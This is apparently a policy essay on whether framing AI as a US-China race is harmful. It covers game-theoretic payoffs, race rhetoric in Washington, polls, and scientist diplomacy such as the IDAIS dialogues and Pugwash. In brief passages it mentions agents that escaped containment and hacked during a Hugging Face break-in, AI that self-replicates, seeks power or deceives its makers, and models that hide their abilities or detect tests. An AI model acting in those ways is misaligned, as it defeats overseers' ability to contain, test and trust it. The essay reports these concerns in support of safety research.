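The United States and China are rivals in AI whether or not anyone calls it a race. In 2017, China's government announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has many peaceful uses, but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. Avoiding the word "race" in diplomacy will not reassure generals who have watched Russia and Ukraine use drones that choose their own targets.

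American silence about the race would not slow China down either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. If the number is 1 and both countries have a capability of 5, each has a security of 0. If one pauses for safety while the other advances to 6, the security of the country that paused falls to −1. The formula includes no penalty for losing control of AI because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. That omission is serious in a guide to what governments should do, but the formula may accurately describe how they think. Employees of AI companies described similar pressure between companies when they asked for government help in July 2026.

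A secure lead could also give the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to speed up its own development until it becomes superintelligent, and he wants the United States to be well ahead when that happens, so that it can use part of its lead to slow down and work on alignment. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, while a lead of one or two months would not. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this point, because in it a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful.

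Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by slowing China down. Transformer reports that he has called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies develops AI quickly, restricts its rivals' access to chips and offers to share the benefits with countries that join it. This is more promising than simply going faster, since a country can deny its rival chips without skipping any of its own safety tests. It also addresses the fear, which Rendall and colleagues consider reasonable, that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall.

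Finally, national security gets the attention of leaders who ignore other warnings, so campaigners who avoid mentioning China give up the argument that has most often persuaded Washington to act. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, but four years later Congress had still not passed any of its main bills on catastrophic risk.

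### Would a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's strategy depends on the United States being willing to slow down once it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would be, noting that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. The safety accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 suggests some concern, but it is voluntary. A government that has spent years telling voters it must win would also find it hard to announce that it was far enough ahead to stop. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies present the risks of a sprint as temporary and worth accepting for a lasting lead that they can later use to set the rules.

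Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even under the assumptions used to justify it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

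- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide the project, but satellites can see huge data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might think it could win, but then it would have to be close behind, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

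Racing would also make a loss of control more likely. Superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for any other country to respond. Such rapid improvement would also give researchers the least time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could use it to dominate their own country, so Americans who raced to protect their democracy from China could still lose it.

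The prediction about war is the most doubtful part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computers that appear to be doing no harm, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which countries that were falling behind often started a conflict, so that even excellent work on AI safety ended in failure. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But the players were not risking their own cities, and they may have been acting out what they had read about AI races.

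Katzke and Futerman's claim that the race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose a country that races alone gets 12 if it keeps control of its superintelligence and 0 if it loses control. Each country still gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that is left behind still gets 0.

| Chance of losing control, as leaders see it | Average payoff for racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
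|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 9.6 | 71% |
| 50% | 6 | 20% |

At a 5% risk, racing alone is worth more than the 10 that each country gets when both hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. Above about 17%, it becomes a stag hunt, and the more dangerous leaders think superintelligence is, the less they need to trust each other to hold back. The numbers are invented, but the example may help explain why the two sides in this dispute talk past each other. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable, so he sees a strong temptation to race and little reason to rely on a rival's promises. Someone who expects to lose control of superintelligence sees nothing to gain from breaking such a promise.

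*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accepts that a country might be justified in racing if its rival were certain to race. But it argues that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country can influence its rival's decision through deterrence and cooperation. So what Americans say and do could affect China's choice if it hasn't already decided to race, though American silence would not stop it if it has.

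This applies to export controls too. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a country that increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.4 can raise its safety from 0.5 to 1. But if the controls also double enmity to 0.8, its safety stays at 0.5. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* calls for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives Chinese leaders a clear reason to fear for their security. Amodei could make the case for export controls without that language.

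### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is anything to win in an AI race. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI has no comparable endpoint. A country that is ahead this year still has to compete next year. To win for good, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to develop AI or frighten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who mean this by "winning" should tell the public. A summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly criticizes the US government for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor.

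A lead in AI is also hard to keep, because competitors learn from the leader. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a serious race, governments would also use espionage. The faster the leader advances, the more its competitors can learn from it, so a race could well produce a lead too narrow to leave time for caution.

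Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and skills that are difficult to copy, while advances in AI spread through published papers and staff who change employers. This difference favours Amodei's strategy over Aschenbrenner's, because a country can withhold chips from a rival more easily than ideas.

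Self-improving AI is a harder problem for their argument. If AI systems could speed up their own development enough, a lead of a few months might grow until no one could catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but Anthropic was already using its own model to write most of its code by May 2026, and no one knows how far AI's role in its own development will go. A better metaphor can't settle whether AI has a finish line, because that depends partly on the technology.

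Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines and toxic chemicals. A politician could accept their whole argument and still support export controls, a larger electricity supply and better protection against spies, but she would have to stop saying that a safety test means surrender.

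### The attention hazard

Warnings about superintelligence usually combine the claim that it would be enormously powerful with the claim that nobody knows how to control it. An official who believes only the first claim has a new reason to build it. Telling a government that AI will be decisive may therefore make it want to build AI first. This is an attention hazard, a danger that someone creates by pointing out something others had overlooked.

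The payoffs above show how such a warning can backfire. A leader who sees a 20% chance of losing control values racing alone at 9.6, slightly less than the 10 he would get if both sides held back. Now a scientist persuades him that superintelligence would be worth 20 to whoever controlled it, not 12, but leaves his estimate of the risk unchanged. Racing alone is now worth 16, so it is the better choice even if he fully trusts the rival's promise to hold back. To make restraint the better choice again, the scientist would have to convince him that the chance of losing control was above 50%.

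Something like this may have happened in the Biden administration. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, senior officials grew more concerned about AGI and concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from reaching it first. People who had studied catastrophic risk helped shape the policy. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published *Racing to the Precipice*. But American officials had been worried about Chinese AI since 2017, and the main export controls came before ChatGPT, so warnings about AGI were neither the only cause nor the first.

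Leaders' doubts about advanced AI can reduce some dangers, a point campaigners rarely mention. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close and saw winning as getting the world to use American technology, which is a much less dangerous contest than a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent a rival from building it. However, these leaders are also likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

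The risk is greatest with a government that hasn't decided whether to race. China's public documents suggest that its leaders see AI as something like electricity. If they do, a foreign visitor who tells them that superintelligence would let the United States dominate the world forever might persuade them to start the programme that Americans already fear. Keeping quiet would not prevent this, because American politicians and executives often make the same claim in public, and anyone in Beijing can read *Situational Awareness*. Those speakers are less likely to tell China's leaders that the winner would not control superintelligence either.

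Advocates who brief foreign officials would therefore do better to focus on the evidence that developers can't control their systems than on what superintelligence could do for a country. Even this evidence carries some risk. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI could not contain its own agents, but it also showed how well those agents could hack, which might interest an intelligence service more.

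## What has race language done in practice?

American politicians and companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to defend export controls, public spending and lighter regulation. The idea very probably helped produce the export controls. The people behind most of the other policies had strong reasons to want them anyway. Nobody has yet documented a case in which a developer skipped a safety measure because of China.

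### How the idea reached Washington

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's national AI plan of 2017. That same year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' personal data. He warned them that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared reply to any proposal to split up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes appear in *US-China AI Race* (2023) by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

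Congress gave the idea official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Alongside racing, the commission's 2019 report favoured official talks with China and Russia about AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command. Readers had overlooked this support for talks, according to a critical Carnegie Endowment (2019) commentary. The commission's final report, in 2021, said that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed that October, its leaders founded a privately funded successor with the same goals.

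Jason Matheny, one of the officials who had come to the subject by studying catastrophic risk, also worked at the commission. Transformer, citing Wired, attributes the key work on export controls to him, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and others who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. The centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Transformer also receives money from the foundation, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's role.

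The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the officials' concern narrowed in 2021 and 2022 from anyone misusing advanced AI to China in particular, which they thought was likely to misuse it and might reach AGI first. That shift is easy for someone who expects somebody to build AGI regardless, but reaching it first guards only against misuse, since a well-meaning government can also lose control of an AI system.

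Rendall and colleagues report that by 2024, a body that advises Congress on China was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had pitched the idea seven years earlier.

### How common the idea was in print

CSET, the Georgetown centre where some of those officials had worked, tried to measure how often people wrote about AI as a contest. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for phrases like "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent", and noted whether each writer was explaining events, urging a change or criticising the comparison.

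The number of articles that used race language grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan that supposedly started the panic. CSET's count is still consistent with that account, because it included contests between companies, and because there were fewer articles about AI in 2015, so a handful could change the share.

Most writers used race language to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to urge action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits AI Now's account of who promoted it. Outside the United States, those who used it this way came mainly from the French and Russian governments. China's government isn't on that list, but the search covered only three English-language publications and could easily have missed Chinese officials.

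*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. CSET reports that competition was the most common of the four across more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020. Both studies end before ChatGPT's release. They also count words, so they can't show whether race language changed officials' decisions.

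### Export controls

The October 2022 chip controls are the best evidence that race language changed policy. The commission had recommended tighter controls the year before, people close to it did much of the work on the new rules, and the rules make sense only as a way to hold back China.

But an official could have supported the controls just to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, without believing in a race to AGI. The controls came before most of the Biden administration's concern about AGI, so the belief that whoever built it first would dominate permanently probably did more to keep them in place than to start them. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to the subject of China.

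The Trump administration kept the race language but changed the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. All of them said they wanted America to win, so the word "race" can't have settled whether to sell chips to China. They disagreed about what winning means. Selling the chips looks reckless if AGI is close and the first country to build it gains lasting dominance, but if the contest is for customers, refusing to sell seems to help Chinese chipmakers.

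The controls are also poor evidence that race language makes development reckless, because no American company had to drop a safety test to comply with them.

### Public money and data centres

AI Now calls the race with China perhaps "the single most productive argument" for government support of the AI industry. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Companies that had urged the Pentagon to spend more benefited. Scale AI, whose chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States, won a contract worth $249 million in 2022.

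Race language probably contributed to that increase, since the commission had asked for more money on those grounds. It is hard to say how much, because AI was improving quickly and the armed forces would have wanted more of it even if China had made no progress.

The Pentagon's AI budget is also tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centres. They are spending it because they expect to make money and are afraid of one another. In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, from building data centres faster to loosening copyright rules on training data. Since OpenAI gave the same reason for everything it wanted, it would probably have wanted most of it anyway.

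The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens by declaring a race for global dominance. It promises faster approval for AI infrastructure, which may well have brought some projects forward. By 2026, local opponents were blocking data centres despite the talk of a race.

### Arguments against regulation

Race language could damage safety most directly by stopping governments from making rules. Companies have tried to use it that way. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills threatened national security, in part because one would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were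 linked to.

None of the four bills became law, but the industry also had many other arguments and a great deal of money. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden reversed the China argument, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Even Schmidt's commission warned that the concentration of AI in a few companies threatened American competitiveness. Fear of China can therefore be used to argue for regulating technology companies as well as against it.

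People who make this argument also assume that Chinese companies operate without rules. AI Now points out that China was fining Alibaba and Tencent and writing data protection laws while American lobbyists warned that a federal privacy law would hold the United States back.

In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the lobbying may have contributed, but his published reasons were mainly that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. The following year he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk, while a group that Meta funds was running advertisements about the race with China.

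Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI shows how race language can accompany a decision without causing it. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But six months earlier, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order.

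The effect on regulation could still be larger than these cases suggest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that race framing has led both parties to put innovation first, with Democrats defending safety rules largely by arguing that good ones help American companies. If so, some politicians may never draft rules they would otherwise have proposed, and there would be no record of this effect. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump cited China when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Two weeks later he accepted voluntary safety promises from the companies. He may not have made them compulsory because he feared China, but ordinary Republican dislike of regulation could also explain it.

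### The missile gap

American fears of falling behind a rival have been badly wrong before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence analysts soon warned that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still more than the true number of about four.

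The false belief in a missile gap helped to enlarge the American arsenal. President Eisenhower doubted the gap but sped up missile programmes under public pressure, and Kennedy expanded them within months of taking office. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Johnson, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But the false belief does not fully explain the buildup. McNamara settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles years after he learned that the gap did not exist, partly because the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more.

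In AI too, people who stood to gain from the fear helped to spread it, and outsiders had no good way to check their claims. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project is the closest match, though the official who looked into it wasn't convinced. The public may be making a similar mistake. The strongest public models are American, but according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of Americans in June 2026 thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% thought the opposite, and a third were not sure.

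But correcting that mistake would not end the argument for racing. Kennedy said that America was behind and had to catch up, while Trump says it has to stay ahead because it is "leading China, and all others". The dispute over AI is also largely about intentions, which are harder to verify than launch sites that can be photographed. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI, which does not sound like a crash programme. But Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

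AI is also funded differently from missiles. The government paid for every missile, so a false estimate could directly affect the defence budget. Companies pay for most AI development, and they would still compete with one another if officials in Washington stopped worrying about China.

### What Americans would give up for the lead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but how strongly they want it depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher and 37% gave it a 10. RAND overstates this result when it concludes that the public sees winning as a top national priority, because respondents didn't have to weigh leadership against anything else.

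In 2026, Pew Research Center offered answer choices in words instead of numbers and found less enthusiasm. 43% of respondents said leadership was extremely or very important, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30 (56% against 26%).

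American voters want both AI safety and a lead over China, but most choose safety if they can't have both. In March 2025, a survey by Change Research, an American polling firm, found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China down. The firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them.

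The margin was narrower in the September 2026 poll for Politico, in which reportedly 43% would accept a loss of American leadership in AI for the sake of safety and 37% would not. Change Research described the loss only as a possibility, which is easier to accept than a certainty.

Quinnipiac found that 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development, in a question that didn't mention China. The large gap between that result and these figures may not be due to the mention of China, because the polls asked about different policies, and people may find it easier to agree to "standards" than to giving something up. A pollster could test this by proposing the same rule to everyone and telling a random half that it might help China.

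Most of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups who worried about China favoured a binding international agreement. They seem to have objected only to restraint by one side, which may explain the reluctance. A campaigner who proposes limits on both countries might win over people like them, though a few focus groups can't show how many there are.

### An experiment with three texts about an arms race

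Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults to test whether race language changes opinion. They published the results in 2019 in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in systems for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read one of three short news articles or no article.

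They asked everyone how much they agreed with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Article | Main message | Person quoted | Effect on support for military investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little or none |
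| War risk | An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Fell by 27% |
| Common humanity | An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should be for the good of all | Stephen Hawking | Little or none |

The nationalist article hardly changed anyone's mind. This is some evidence against the view that race language easily stirs up the public, but it is weaker than it looks because all the participants, even those who read no article, had just been told that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of adding more race language, and can't show what effect the opening lines had.

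The war-risk article's result is harder to interpret because the common humanity article contained the same warning about war but didn't produce the same drop in support for military spending. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive than Hawking, or perhaps Hawking's appeal to the good of all people drew attention away from the danger. With three articles and two statements, one striking result could also be due to chance. Even if the effect was real, Musk's reputation has changed so much since then that the same article might not work now.

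Overall, people agreed weakly with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many evidently saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it. Only the people who had read about the risk of war tended to treat the two as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners who warn about an arms race need to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. Change Research's poll supports the same advice, because voters wanted both the lead and strict rules until the pollster made them choose.

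### Evidence from inside governments and companies

Race language may matter more for its effect on leaders and developers than for its effect on public opinion. The theory is that they take fewer precautions because they fear a rival, and no survey of ordinary Americans can test that. Samm Sacks, a New America researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. By weakening their case, race language might help create the race it describes. But the evidence is one person's remark, and someone who wanted Americans to soften their language would have had reason to make it.

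Better evidence would come from records of specific decisions, such as a company email cancelling a safety test because of DeepSeek, or a memo in which an official cites China as her reason for dropping a rule she had favoured. Congressional subpoenas or lawsuits may turn up such documents, but investigators would still have to separate fear of China from fear of American competitors, since a company that worries about DeepSeek usually worries about Google too.

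## How do scientists and advocates reach foreign governments?

Scientists and advocates usually reach a foreign government through people it already listens to, such as its own scientists, former officials and the experts it nominates to international panels. These channels have given governments some shared terms for the dangers of AI and kept rival countries talking, but nobody has shown that any of them led to a binding limit on advanced AI.

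### Joint statements by scientists

An American who urges China to be more careful with AI has a credibility problem, because the United States would gain if China slowed down. A Chinese scientist has the same problem in Washington. If the two sign the same warning, each can take it to their own government, whose officials will find it harder to dismiss as a foreign trick.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are based on this idea. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first in October 2023 near Oxford. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group has met five times and issued a statement each time.

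| Meeting | Main worry | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Compulsory registration of the most capable models, independent audits, and a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives its makers | A ban on developing such systems, and on AI that enables cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
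| Venice, September 2024 | A catastrophe that could come at any time | An international body linking national safety authorities, proof of safety from developers, and funds for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers and escapes their control | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that countries can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
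| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Coordinated prevention by states, better protection of critical infrastructure, and stronger safeguards on advanced models |

The early requests were drastic. Under the Oxford statement, printed in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), developers would immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line and every copy of it. In Venice the scientists added that a developer should have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that its design is unlikely to cause harm, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Their proposals, reprinted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, include methods that would let one state check another's claims about AI safety without learning its secrets. Two countries in a stag hunt would need something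 like this to trust each other.

The London statement focuses on a different danger. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. They mentioned loss of control as one of the challenges that would follow. The change in focus makes diplomatic sense because Washington and Beijing can both oppose a criminal who shuts down a power grid without having to stop building their own most advanced systems. But agreement on criminals may not extend to superintelligence, and support won on the issue of jobs may not either.

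The dialogues have given scientists access to senior Chinese officials. The scientists presented their statements to these officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the officials reportedly reacted to the Beijing red lines with enthusiasm. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* adds that Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with officials during the 2025 visit. But enthusiasm at a meeting doesn't commit officials to anything, and the red lines have not become international law. In September 2025 a larger group, including many signatories of an earlier statement on red lines, called at the United Nations for an agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that this call did not specify what the lines should be. With less than a month left before the deadline, no such agreement is in force.

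### What Pugwash achieved

The scientists in Beijing wrote that international cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear war. Gardels compares their dialogues with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to jointly warn about nuclear weapons. About thirty of them met two years later in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences that followed won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

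The clearest example of their influence concerns missile defence. A system that can stop half of all incoming missiles gives the other side a reason to build twice as many. Between 1961 and 1975, a group of American and Soviet scientists met after Pugwash conferences to discuss disarmament. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel says that the Americans convinced their Soviet colleagues of the danger, and that those colleagues then convinced their leaders. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still rejecting American arguments for limiting missile defences in 1967, but his government signed a treaty that strictly limited them in 1972.

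Another possible reason Soviet leaders changed their minds is that by 1972 the United States was building its own system, and they may have feared it would work better than theirs. Von Hippel also credits the American public. Congress didn't start listening to the scientists who said the system was easy to defeat until residents objected to the US Army's plan to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. People who now oppose data centres in their towns might similarly get legislators to listen to AI scientists.

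A second example shows how easily people can give a conference too much credit. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed "black boxes" of instruments to detect underground nuclear tests from the tremors. British Pugwash (2025) says the meeting influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But that treaty still allowed underground tests, largely because the two governments could not agree on how to inspect for them, which was the problem the black boxes were meant to address.

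Some of the praise also comes from people who took part. In a 1972 memorandum, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Soviet scientist who had co-chaired the Soviet-American group, credited Pugwash proposals with six arms agreements, according to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

Historians who did not take part are also fairly positive. In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that such movements influenced both governments, even though officials on each side tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to a review in Physics Today. He has since written in a forum at ISSF, an academic site on international security, that newer research covers the Soviet side in much more detail than he could. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, explains that the question is still hard to settle because the organisation was complicated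 and its meetings were private. Privacy let Soviet physicists speak freely, but it also meant that historians have few records of what they said.

If von Hippel is right about missile defence, Pugwash worked because experts changed other experts' minds on a technical question, and those experts had access to their leaders. The five AI dialogues also have that access, but it is less clear that they have changed anyone's mind, since the founders on both sides already agreed that AI was dangerous when the dialogues started.

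### Evidence without recommendations

Governments can be reluctant to accept a text that tells them what to do, even if they agree with its reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this by making no specific policy recommendations. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the series. For the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, quotes Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, as saying the original idea was to build "a shared evidence base" because governments had many questions about AI and did not agree on the technical facts.

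Governments may be more willing to accept a report that presents evidence without recommendations than a list of demands. Officials in Washington and Beijing can both accept that researchers trained an agent to collect a coin and that it learned the wrong goal. If the report then called for a halt to training, officials would have to work out how a halt would affect their own country's position, and the expert Beijing nominated would have to justify the call at home. In July 2026, the UN's new scientific panel on AI also chose not to make recommendations. Its leaders, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, said that recommendations would politicise its evidence.

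The safety reports appear to have influenced officials. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting of policy experts in July. Participants said that the reports' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and affect which risks officials track. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk also drew on the first report for its rules on reporting incidents. At a summit in India, a panel comparing countries' rules used the 2026 edition as its common reference, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*.

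However, a government can adopt the categories without adopting any limits, and it can quote selectively from a text that contains no requests. Xu's article in China Daily, a state newspaper, reported the dangers fairly, including that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) after its release. But it also picked out the passages on China's growing share of notable models and on its safety framework, so a Chinese reader would learn that AI is risky and that China is handling it well.

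*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the safety research that its contributors consider most urgent. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and the contributors explicitly say that it is not a policy document. On loss of control, for example, they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of their Chinese counterparts Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The 2025 edition involved experts from 11 countries, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*.

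The contributors argue that rivals can share much of this research "at little to no competitive cost". If a Chinese laboratory finds a better way to catch a model that is hiding its abilities, an American company can use the method without China losing anything. This isn't true of all safety research. A method that makes AI agents more reliable also makes them more useful, and a good test of whether a model can hack a power station partly shows how to hack one. The contributors exempt sensitive intellectual property, a category companies may interpret broadly.

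The contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. They leave it to governments to create those reasons through policy. A document like this can bring Huawei and OpenAI staff together because it avoids that part of the problem, which is the hardest.

### Unofficial visits

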